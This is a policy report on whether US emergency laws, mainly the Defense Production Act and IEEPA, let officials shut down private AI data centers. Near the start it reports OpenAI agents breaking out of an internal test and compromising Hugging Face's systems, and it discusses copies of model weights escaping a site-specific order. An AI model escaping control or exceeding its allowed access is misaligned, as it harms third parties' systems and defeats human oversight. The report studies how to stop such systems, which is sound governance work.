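# Emergency legal powers to shut down AI data centers in the United States, Europe and the Gulf

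## What does it take to shut down a private data center by law?

A data center is a building, or group of buildings, that houses computers and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. The largest new ones hold hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, which companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models and run them for customers. Governments own few of these sites, so to shut one down in an emergency, a government usually has to order a private company to act, take control of the company's property, or cut off something the site depends on. Officials need a law that authorizes them to take any of these steps.

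*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) names four dangers that might lead a government to shut down a data center: AI systems that escape human control, misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, war between rival states, and an extreme concentration of power. A limited loss of control has already happened. In July 2026, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), some 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an internal test, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's own defenses stopped the intrusion, without action by any public authority.

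Few laws deal with stopping an AI system. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. No American instrument specific to AI lets anyone halt a system in operation. Bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would change this, but Congress had not passed any of them when Perez wrote in October. Officials would have to use statutes written for wartime production, sanctions, electricity shortages, criminal investigation or public order.

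### Who controls what

Several companies usually share control of one AI data center. The site in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, for example, stands on the campus of a company called Lancium. According to Crusoe (2024), which designs, builds and operates the site, funds of the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure sponsored the first two buildings, and one large cloud company took all the space on a long lease. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics identified that tenant as Oracle. The database of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI infrastructure, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips, OpenAI as their user and American Electric Power as the energy company.

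In this report, the data center operator is the company that runs the building and its machines. The developer is the company that trained an AI model and controls its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. At Abilene, Crusoe and Oracle split the operator's role, with Crusoe running the buildings and Oracle owning the computers inside.

Most frontier AI developers, those at the leading edge of the field, rent the chips they use rather than own them, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Some of the five also develop their own models. When one company owns the chips, runs the site and trains the model, a single shutdown order can cover most of the relevant operations. If different companies fill these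 roles, the order may bind only one of them and leave the others free to continue.

| Who | What they control | What can continue if they alone obey an order |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | The land, the building, the lease | The tenant's computing, until the lease ends or a court evicts the tenant |
| Data center operator | Entry to the site, power and cooling for the machines | The same model at another operator's site |
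| Cloud company (often also the operator) | The chips and the customer's account | The same model on a rival's chips |
| Developer | The model, its weights and the work it does | Other customers' work at the same site |
| Electricity supplier | The grid connection | Anything that the site's own generators can power |
| Network carriers | The fiber lines to the outside | Computing inside the building, and traffic on other carriers' lines |

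The carriers are the least visible of these companies, and they are often separate firms with many customers. Zayo, an American fiber company, serves all the major cloud companies and the big AI laboratories, according to Fierce Network's *Zayo's long-haul business is going gangbusters because of AI*.

### The forms an order can take

The mildest legal power is a prohibition order, which requires a company to stop an activity but lets it keep its property. Perez cites an example from aviation. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency order of prohibition for two models of the Boeing 737, and airlines kept the aircraft but could not fly them. Such an order is short to write and needs no government staff on the site, but it depends on the company obeying. If a company would rather pay a fine, or disputes the order's validity, it can leave the machines on, and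 the government then needs another power to enforce the order.

Requisition goes further. The state takes property, or the use of property or services, normally for payment. The owner need not consent, but the state must decide whose property to take. Epoch AI's estimate of the Abilene data center's capital cost in March 2026 was $7.8 billion, including $5.4 billion for computing hardware. A government that requisitioned only the land and buildings would hold less than a third of the site's value, and none of the chips. Payment could also be large. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. A forced halt differs from a late opening, but the figure suggests how much a company might claim. It is also unclear whether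 a power to requisition a data center includes a power to leave it idle, because legislatures mostly wrote requisition laws so that the state could use what it took.

Investigators can also seize machines or data as evidence of a crime, and any shutdown is a side effect. They must suspect an offense, they usually need a judge's warrant, and they can take only what may serve as evidence. If a copy of the data would be enough, the owner has a good argument for keeping the machines running.

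The state can take over a company's management without taking ownership. It appoints an administrator or replaces the directors, and the company's own engineers carry out the new management's decisions. This is useful for a shutdown because the administrator gains control of the passwords, the contracts and the staff who know the site, and may be able to direct the company's other sites as well. But it is a drastic step to take against a solvent business, and laws that allow it tend to limit it to particular sectors or kinds of failure.

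Finally, officials can tell the electricity supplier or the network carriers to cut service. These companies have less at stake in the dispute than the developer and may be more willing to comply. But a cut would affect every customer at the site, including any hospital or bank that rents space there.

A government may need more than one of these. It could begin with a prohibition order against the developer, then move to requisition or a takeover if the developer ignored the order.

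### Legal speed and reach

Powers from different countries can be compared by their legal speed and reach. Legal speed is the time from a decision to act until an order binds the person who must obey it. Reach is the persons, property, activities and places that the order can lawfully cover.

Legal speed depends heavily on the trigger, the fact or formal finding that a law requires before anyone can use the power. Some triggers, such as a declaration of emergency, need only a signature. Others require evidence, consultation, or notice to the company with time to reply. If a minister decides to act at 9 a.m., the statute requires a written finding, and an official serves the order on the company at 3 p.m., the legal speed is six hours.

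The data center is still running when the order is issued. The company may need until the next evening to shut down in good order, or it may refuse, and the time to compliance then depends on fines, police or a further order. The government may also have the legal power to stop a system but lack the practical means. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional in cases such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly technical capacity in cases involving physical harm or agents. Such incidents are very different from the closure of a data center, but they are a reason to treat the time needed to get an order separately from the time needed to shut down.

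Courts usually review a shutdown order after it is issued, when the company challenges it, and a judge who suspends the order can allow the machines to restart within days. Under other laws, a judge must approve the order first, as with most search warrants, which adds to the time needed to issue it. One power can therefore look faster than another because court review comes later.

The reach of a shutdown order depends partly on which activities it restricts. Barnett and colleagues distinguish restrictions on training a model, on post-training (further adjustment of a trained model) and on inference (running it). An order that forbids only training does not stop a finished model from running.

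Location is an even harder problem, because an order against one building can end a large training run but leave a copy of the model running elsewhere. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of only a few, and that the weights of the top openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. To stop the copy as well, the order has to bind the developer wherever it operates or every company that might host the model. However, Barnett also notes that most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are still in relatively few large data centers, so a government would not have to deal with an unmanageable number of sites.

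An order can also affect more people than it targets. In June 2026 the US government told the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

### Where the computing is

A data center's host state is the country where it stands. Its home state is the country where the company that owns or operates it is based. The two often differ, and Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report* that neither link by itself gives a government control. They count nine positions in the AI supply chain for companies headquartered in Switzerland and one for activity on Swiss soil.

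The United States comes first by either measure. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up there and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs records. The American share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a report by 何 (2026) for a Taiwanese news service. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, reproduces an estimate that the European Union has less than 5 percent. These shares are only a rough guide to where frontier AI runs, because they count chips used for any purpose and Epoch AI believes that much of the world's AI capacity is not in the hands of the top frontier developers.

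This report covers Europe more for its laws and expected growth than for its present capacity. The EU has its own AI statute, its member states and the United Kingdom keep separate emergency powers, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects 21 gigawatts of capacity in Europe by 2031. The report covers the Gulf monarchies for the capacity they may soon have. The same forecast lists announced sites of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 gigawatts across three projects in Saudi Arabia, though announced sites do not always reach full size. The United States and the Emirates top the Carnegie paper's ranking of places to build, and Washington has cleared advanced chips for both Gulf states (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). China hosts more capacity than Europe and the Gulf do today, but American export controls make it an unlikely location for an American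 cloud company's most advanced site, which is the kind considered here.

### The test case

In a hypothetical case, a landlord owns the land and building of a 300-megawatt data center. A US cloud company, the data center operator, rents them, owns the chips and runs the site. A US developer uses the chips to run its newest AI system, and a Gulf state's investment fund holds shares in the developer. Officials believe the developer has lost control of the system. The developer disagrees and refuses to stop it.

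The size is realistic. Abilene had 288 megawatts of total capacity in March 2026, with computing power equal to about 255,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is a little over 1 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 averaged about 206 megawatts, and the biggest exceeded 1,000.

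The landlord and the cloud company have done nothing wrong, so a power that applies only to wrongdoers won't reach the companies best able to turn the machines off. The Gulf fund gives the case the foreign interest that certain American powers require, but it is a shareholder and doesn't run anything. The officials' belief may or may not amount to the finding that a given law requires. Their task is easier than it might be in a real case because they know which site to close. In the Hugging Face intrusion, nobody outside OpenAI knew where the agents came from, and OpenAI needed four days to trace them.

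If an American cloud company and an American developer use a data center in Texas, the United States is both host state and home state. If the data center is near Frankfurt, the companies are still subject to American law, but the building, power lines and staff are subject to German and European law. In Abu Dhabi, the host government may also own the fund that holds the shares.

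## Does the Defense Production Act let a president order a data center to stop?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) does not expressly allow the president to close a business. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could steer private industry toward military needs. The closest thing to a shutdown power is a directive, a type of order in the Commerce Department's regulations that can forbid a company to use a facility. Officials who had prepared the paperwork could probably issue a directive against a data center within a day or two. The company would have strong grounds to challenge it, because a shutdown would not provide the supplies that Congress wrote the Act to obtain.

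Three of the Act's seven original titles remain in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I covers priorities and allocations, Title III provides money to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and general powers. Title II would have been more useful for a shutdown because it let the president requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, and formally repealed it in 2009. A president therefore can't use the DPA to take a data center or its chips. Taking them without a statute would be risky, because the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of steel mills in 1952.

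### Priority orders and allocations

Section 101(a) of the Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the president two powers. He may require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for the national defense and to perform it ahead of all its other work. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for the same purpose.

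Presidents have delegated both powers. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 assigns them to separate departments for food, energy, health resources, civil transportation and water, and to the Secretary of Commerce for everything else, including computing. Before Commerce can act, the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must determine in writing that the program in question is necessary or appropriate for the national defense.

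The military uses the priority power routinely. An agency rates a contract DO or DX. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. If the Air Force placed a DX-rated order for computing with a cloud company that had no spare chips, the company would have to take chips from another customer, but it could delay that customer's work only as much as the rated order required. A priority order therefore interrupts private work only as a side effect of supplying the government.

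An allocation applies to a whole supply of something rather than to one contract. Congress rewrote section 101(b) in 1953 to end most control of civilian goods. Under that subsection, the president may not use either power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding both that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that there is no other way to meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

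The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for control of general distribution. So an order covering one 300-megawatt site would probably not need them, though an order covering every advanced AI chip in the country probably would. It is somewhat unclear whether they would be needed to control computing sold as a service, because section 101(b) mentions only materials, but the Act defines materials to include services ancillary to their use.

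A president can make the findings quickly. In March 2020, five days after declaring a national emergency over COVID-19, President Trump signed an order that found in a single sentence that masks, ventilators and other health resources met both conditions.

### What counts as national defense

Both powers depend on the meaning of "national defense", which Congress has defined far more broadly than military production. The definition in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2023) also covers energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means physical or computer systems so vital that losing them would badly damage national security, the economy or public health.

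Stopping an AI system that was attacking power grids or hospital networks would easily count as promoting the national defense, because the Commerce rules already list protecting critical infrastructure among the approved purposes for priorities and allocations. In the test case, nobody has yet shown that the system is attacking anything. Officials could still describe the halt as emergency preparedness, which under federal disaster law includes measures against accidental or man-made disasters. Because section 101(a) leaves the judgment to the president, a court would probably hesitate to second-guess his view of the danger. The difficulty is that the section lets him promote the national defense only by prioritizing contracts or allocating something.

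### The directive

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the current allocation rules in *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) and amended them in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). The rules provide for three kinds of allocation order, including set-asides, which make a company reserve capacity for future rated orders, and allotments, which cap the quantity of something available for a particular use.

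The remaining kind, the directive, requires a person to "take or refrain from taking certain actions", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions*. The rule's examples include orders to stop producing an item, to "prohibit the use of selected materials, services, or facilities", and to divert them from one purpose to another.

Read on its own, this wording covers a data center. The Act defines facilities to include nearly every type of building and the services connected with its use. Chips count as materials because they are components or products, and computing sold to a developer is a service in the ordinary sense. A directive could therefore forbid the cloud company from using the site or from running one customer's system there. Because a "person" can be any company, Commerce could also order the developer not to run the system on any machine in the United States.

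The argument against such an order is that a regulation can't authorize more than the statute does, and the statute only lets the president "allocate". Allocating chips means sharing them out among users or uses, and an order to leave them idle gives them to nobody. The Act's policy findings support this reading because they describe diverting facilities from ordinary use to defense purposes when defense needs can't otherwise be met in time.

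Both sides can find some support in past orders. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, under a wartime statute that granted the power to allocate materials and facilities in nearly the same words as section 101(a). The Supreme Court refused the owners compensation in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). So the government has used an allocation power to close private businesses. But the Board wanted the miners and their equipment for copper and other metals needed for the war. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the DPA itself to bar exports of certain masks and gloves without its approval, which kept them available to American hospitals. Both orders restricted what companies could do, and in doing so conserved a resource for someone else to use.

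Officials could try to fit a shutdown into this pattern by naming a resource that it would free, such as electricity for a strained grid or chips for investigators. This would work better if the need were real. If every public statement concerned the danger of the AI system, a judge might well conclude that the shortage was a pretext. Officials could instead argue that protection is itself a purpose of the Act. The policy section calls for using the Act's powers to reduce vulnerability to terrorist attacks and limit the damage from them, which would help more in a case of terrorist misuse than in a case of lost control. But a policy statement doesn't expand the meaning of "allocate", and the company has the better argument on the text.

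The Commerce rules allow an allocation order only if priority orders can't secure enough of a material, service or facility for national defense, or if using priority orders would severely disrupt supplies to the normal economy. Commerce must also distribute the burden equitably among suppliers and may not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order that closes one company's site because of what runs there would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. Every order must also have start and end dates, so an open-ended halt would require renewals.

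A president might avoid these limits by signing the order himself, because the duty to make and follow allocation rules falls on the agency heads to whom he delegates the power. Trump's 2020 order shows how quickly a president can change that delegation. The president would still have to show that he was allocating something.

### Deadlines, penalties and the liability shield

The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) gives a company that receives a rated order fifteen working days to accept or reject it if it is a DO order, and ten if it is a DX order. Orders for emergency preparedness can set deadlines as short as six hours if a disaster has already happened, or twelve if one is imminent. The company may reject an order for a service it doesn't perform, and it must reject one it can't fill on time.

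An allocation order has no such waiting period. Under section 700.35 of the rules, a company must accept and comply with every allocation order it receives. If it can't comply fully, it must tell Commerce immediately, explain why, and comply as far as it can until Commerce changes the order. Commerce can serve the order directly on a company or publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

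A person who willfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime punishable under the Act by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The general federal sentencing statute raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000, or to twice the gain or loss from the offense if that is more. Even $200,000 is tiny compared with the cost of a site like Abilene. Executives would worry more about prison, but a prosecution takes months and the government must prove that the refusal was willful. To get a quick result, the president would ask a court for an injunction, which the Act expressly allows.

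The liability shield in section 707 probably matters more than the penalties. It protects a person from damages and penalties for anything that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company that switched off a customer would normally face a claim for breach of contract, but a DPA order would give it a defense, and its lawyers could advise it to comply first and challenge the order afterward. The shield does not protect a company that shuts down after only a phone call from an official, so the company has good reason to insist on a written order.

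### A direct stop order in the test case

To halt the test site directly, the Secretary of Homeland Security would first determine in writing that stopping the developer's system was necessary to protect critical infrastructure. Commerce would then prepare the plan its rules require for any allocation. The plan must describe the situation and the objective, list the facilities and their owners, set the duration, assess the effect on the civilian market and propose any steps to reduce disruption there.

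The rules set no minimum time for this work and require no public hearing. Staff could probably finish in a day if they had prepared a draft in advance, but might need several days if they started from nothing. An authorized Commerce official would sign the directive, and it would bind the cloud company on receipt.

The cloud company would probably comply, because it has no dispute with the government and would have the shield. The machines would then stop despite the developer's objection, and the landlord would not have to do anything. If the developer had a copy of the model with another cloud company, Commerce would need to serve that company too, or rely on a directive against the developer, which has already shown that it won't cooperate. The order would not cover a copy near Frankfurt, because the Act applies only within the United States and its territories.

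If the developer challenged the directive in court, Commerce would have to identify the shortage that justified an allocation and the defense program that would receive the computing. An order that only told the developer to stop would be hard to defend, because no defense program would receive the computing.

### An order diverting all capacity to the government

The government could instead demand the whole site for itself, most simply by having the Defense Department place a DX-rated order for all the computing the data center can provide. The cloud company sells computing, so it could not reject the order as one for a service it doesn't perform. It would have to displace the developer's work to fill the order, and the liability shield would protect it from liability for breaking its contract with the developer.

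This uses the Act for its ordinary purpose, but the government would have to pay. If the site matched Abilene's 255,000 H100-equivalents and the price were $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be roughly $12 million a day. The government would also need a use for the capacity, because the priorities rules forbid anyone to use a rated order to obtain more of an item than they need. An agency could not properly buy the entire site's capacity just to leave it idle. Defending networks against the runaway system or examining how it behaved might be real uses, but neither is likely to need every chip.

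A rated order could also be slow, because the cloud company would normally have ten working days to answer a DX order. The six-hour deadline applies only to emergency preparedness orders issued after a disaster has occurred. In the test case, the harm is still only a belief, so twelve hours is the safer assumption.

Commerce could avoid the acceptance period by issuing a directive that diverted the site from the developer's work to a named defense program. The rule gives diversion as an example, and the Act's policy findings expressly mention it. This would be the government's best DPA order against the test site if the government had a real use for the computing and could show that ordinary rated orders would not secure enough of it. But the order would take only this site's chips away from the developer, which could restart the system on a rival's machines unless a second order bound the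 developer too.

### The Act's other powers

The rest of the Act offers officials some help with preparation and pressure, but no clear way to switch off a running site.

| Power | What it allows | Effect on a running data center |
|---|---|---|
| Section 101(c), domestic energy | Allocating materials, equipment and services to maximize energy supplies, after findings of scarcity and need | Might move generators or transformers away from the site |
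| Section 102, hoarding | Banning the accumulation of designated scarce materials beyond reasonable needs | Could limit purchases of new chips, but not the use of installed ones |
| Title III, finance | Loans, purchases and subsidies | None without the company's consent |
| Section 705, information | Demanding records and reports, by subpoena if necessary | Tells officials what is at the site |
| Section 708, voluntary agreements | Joint emergency planning by companies, with protection from antitrust law | Could prepare a shutdown that the companies agree to carry out |
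| Section 721, foreign investment | Blocking or unwinding certain foreign investments | Might force the Gulf fund to sell its shares while the machines keep running |

Section 101(c) stays in force even when the rest of Title I expires. It would suit a case in which the grid really needed equipment from the site. Using it to stop a dangerous AI system would raise the same pretext problem as an ordinary allocation.

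### Uses and threats against AI companies

The government's first major use of the DPA on AI developers relied on the law's power to gather information. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reports from companies developing powerful models and from owners of large computing clusters. The interim thresholds were 10^26 operations for training a model and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so about 100,000 of them would reach the cluster threshold. A site the size of Abilene would have about two and a half times that capacity.

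Owners had to report where such clusters were and how much computing power each contained. Officials planning a shutdown would want that list. Commerce proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. No court ruled on whether the Act supported the requirement. Even if it did, a duty to report would not have given anyone authority to stop a cluster.

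In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to obtain wider use of Anthropic's Claude AI models. It wanted the military to be able to use them for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline and threatened either to compel the company under the Act or to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. The Pentagon chose the supply-chain label, and Anthropic sued.

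The Pentagon never issued a DPA order, so the episode did not test the Act's reach over AI models. Amodei's objection would also apply to a shutdown, because a government that calls a system too dangerous to run would struggle to justify an order by saying it needs the system. It could more plausibly say that it needs the chips, which is another reason to prefer a diversion order to a stop order.

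### Whether the Act is in force

On December 5, 2026, the Act was in force, but most of its powers were due to expire in six days. Congress sets the expiration date and has let the powers lapse twice in the last forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The defense authorization act of December 2025 then extended them to September 30, 2026.

The current extension is in H.R. 6500, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027. Section 2004, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moves the expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The president signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

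The administration has used the Act during this extension. In October 2026 it announced up to $150 million for American refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). That funding falls under Title III, so it doesn't clarify how far Title I orders reach.

Another lapse of the Act would disable most of the powers described here. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, an analysis by the law firm Haynes Boone. They could arguably still place rated orders under framework contracts that already carried a rating. If the test case's cloud company held such a contract, the Pentagon might be able to demand computing from it even after December 11. Commerce would have no comparable basis for a new directive.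 A directive issued before the lapse would also be in doubt, because a stop order is not one of the existing contracts or commitments that the Act preserves.

A longer extension, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), has been before Congress since early 2026 and would extend the powers until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on April 15, but by August 13 nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. In June its supporters also submitted matching text in the House as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The September extension changed only the expiry date and left out the bill's reforms.

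Those reforms would narrow Title I by letting the president use it only to address a national emergency that he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also limit control of the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. Before ordering a shutdown, the president would have to sign a declaration, which need not take long. The bill would keep the word "allocate" without settling whether that word covers an order simply to stop.

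## How far does the International Emergency Economic Powers Act reach into an American data center?

Unlike the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) expressly lets the president "prohibit" transactions. Most American sanctions are based on it, and a president could use it within a day to forbid every American company to deal with an AI developer. But the Act covers only threats that come at least in substantial part from abroad, and only property in which a foreigner has an interest. It therefore usually won't apply when an American company loses control of its own system on American soil.

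Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to narrow the economic powers that presidents had been using in peacetime under a 1917 wartime law, the Trading with the Enemy Act. Even so, by September 2025 presidents had declared 77 national emergencies that invoked it, and 46 were still in effect, according to an updated edition of *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024).

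### From a foreign threat to a binding order

To use the Act, the president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the threat must have "its source in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The president then declares a national emergency over it under the National Emergencies Act, a 1976 law on how presidents declare and end emergencies. An executive order sets out the restrictions and usually delegates the details to the Treasury or Commerce Department, which names the companies or transactions covered.

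A president can declare an emergency and act under IEEPA on the same day. President Trump did so on April 2, 2025, when he declared an emergency over trade and announced tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the National Emergencies Act (NEA)* (2025). The president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately afterward, but he doesn't need its approval. Treasury doesn't have to invite public comment either. Under the *Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2022) of Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), a freeze takes effect when the target learns of it or when the notice appears in the Federal Register, whichever comes first. A president can save more time by naming the targets in the executive order itself. President Obama did this in an order on cyberattacks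 that he signed on December 28, 2016, and the freeze began at 12:01 the next morning.

The president can use an existing emergency instead of declaring a new one, but only if it concerns the same threat. The closest existing emergency is the one President Obama declared in 2015 over cyberattacks, which covers malicious activity that originates abroad or is directed from abroad. It would not help much against an American developer, because in June 2025 President Trump limited its main criteria for cyberattacks to foreign persons. Officials would need a new executive order, and probably a new declaration.

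The test case fits the Act's trigger badly, because the trigger depends on where the threat comes from. The developer and the cloud company are American, and officials believe that the loss of control happened at an American site. The Gulf fund owns shares, but nothing suggests that it caused the danger. Having victims abroad would not make the threat foreign either. The answer would change if a foreign intelligence service had taken over the system, or if copies on servers abroad were attacking American networks.

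A president might declare the emergency anyway, and judges would be reluctant to question that decision. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), a federal judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania accepted that declaring an emergency may be a political question that courts cannot review. But she held that courts can still decide whether the action taken under the emergency stays within the powers Congress granted. A company's lawyers would therefore focus on the order, and above all on whether it concerned foreign property.

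### What "any interest" means

The Act covers "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Once an emergency exists, the president may "direct and compel" or "prevent or prohibit" the use of that property and almost any other dealing with it. The company that receives the order can be wholly American, so a cloud company in Texas could receive an order about chips it rents from a foreign owner.

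Treasury interprets the phrase about as broadly as its wording allows. Its cyber rules define an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", and their list of property includes stocks, debts, mortgages and liens.

Courts have mostly accepted broad readings of the Act in terrorism cases. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), an Illinois charity argued that its money was American because an American corporation held legal title to it. The Seventh Circuit held that a foreigner's beneficial interest, meaning the right to benefit from property that someone else legally owns, could be enough to bring the money within the Act. The D.C. Circuit took a similarly broad view a year later when it upheld a freeze on the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity that Treasury had linked to Hamas. Treasury believed that both charities' money supported terrorists abroad, so neither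 decision shows that an ordinary foreign investor would bring an American company's property within the Act.

The result for a data center depends on what exactly the foreigner has an interest in.

| Foreign link | Property with a foreign interest | What an order could stop |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company owns the chips and rents them to the cloud company | The chips | Any use of the chips |
| A foreign bank has a lien on the chips | The chips, as security for the loan | Arguably any use of the chips |
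| A foreign bank made an unsecured loan | The debt | Payments to the bank, but not the computing |
| A foreign customer pays to use the site or the AI system | The customer's contract and data | Service to that customer |
| A foreign fund owns a minority of the developer's shares | The shares and, on a broad reading, the developer's assets | Share sales and dividends, and perhaps the developer's use of the site |

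The Act applies most clearly to chips that are foreign-owned. A foreign bank's lien on the chips is a harder case, because the bank does have a property interest in them but the danger has nothing to do with its loan. A judge might accept that the Act's wording covers the chips and still doubt that Congress meant a loan to give the president control of the whole site.

In the last row, which is the test case, the government would argue that the Gulf fund's investment depends on the developer's model and computing contract, and so gives the fund an indirect interest in both. The developer would reply that a shareholder owns shares, not the company's assets. It could also cite OFAC's 50 percent rule, which automatically freezes a company's property if persons already under sanctions own at least half of the company. A fund with a tenth of the shares would be well below that threshold.

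The 50 percent rule doesn't settle what the statute allows, because Treasury can also name a company individually. But foreigners own shares in nearly every large listed American company, so if a small passive holding were enough, the requirement of a foreign interest would exclude very little. The developer has the better argument unless the fund also controls the company or has rights over the model.

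### The effects of a freeze

Treasury calls a freeze "blocking". The owner keeps title to blocked property, but nobody may transfer it or deal in it without a license. The cyber rules also forbid Americans to provide money, goods or services to a blocked person. If Treasury blocked the developer on similar terms, the cloud company would have to stop renting chips to it, and no other American cloud company could rent chips to it either.

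This would give a blocking order much wider reach than a DPA directive aimed at one site. The developer could not escape the order by moving its system to a rival's chips in Ohio, and the order might also cover American companies' sites abroad. Electricity suppliers would have to cut off any site that the developer ran itself, unless Treasury licensed them to continue. But a freeze is a clumsy way to shut down an AI system, because it would also stop the developer from paying its engineers, including those who know how to contain the system. Treasury would need to license that work at the same time.

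In October 2001 Congress amended IEEPA to let the president block property while an investigation is still under way. In the test case, where officials have a belief but may not have proof, the president could therefore act before there is a final finding about the developer's conduct. The action would still require a foreign threat and a foreign interest.

Such a freeze is vulnerable in court when the target is American. In 2009 a federal judge in Ohio ruled that Treasury had violated the Constitution by freezing the assets of KindHearts, an American charity it was investigating, without a warrant based on probable cause. The Ninth Circuit later held that Treasury had also needed a warrant to freeze the assets of an Oregon charity. To protect an order against the developer, officials could ask a judge for a warrant first, which might delay the order by hours.

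IEEPA's penalties are far heavier than the DPA's. The U.S. Code sets the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 (since raised for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A cloud company that kept serving a blocked developer for one day could owe $24 million, based on the previous section's estimate of $12 million a day for a site the size of Abilene. Willful violations can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. Like the DPA, IEEPA protects companies that comply in good faith, so the cloud company would have little reason to take the developer's side.

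Blocking does not transfer ownership to the government. The president can confiscate property under IEEPA only if the country is fighting an armed conflict or a foreign state or foreign nationals have attacked it, and only from foreigners who he determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. The statute does not say whether a cyberattack counts. If a hostile state's company owned chips in Virginia and had used them in such an attack, the president could take the chips and leave them idle, because the Act lets the government hold what it confiscates. This power would not help in the test case, because the fund has attacked nobody and owns only shares.

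### The exemption for information

IEEPA does not let the president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", imports or exports of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988, after the government had seized magazines and books from countries under embargo, and in 1994 extended it to every format and medium. An older exemption protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value. The government's best-known attempt to use IEEPA against a digital service failed because of these two exemptions.

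On August 6, 2020, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to prohibit dealings with TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Commerce published its list of banned dealings 43 days later. The list would have banned the app from American app stores starting September 27. It would also have banned internet hosting, content delivery, and certain contracts to carry the app's traffic starting November 12. AI developers buy the same kinds of service from data centers and network carriers.

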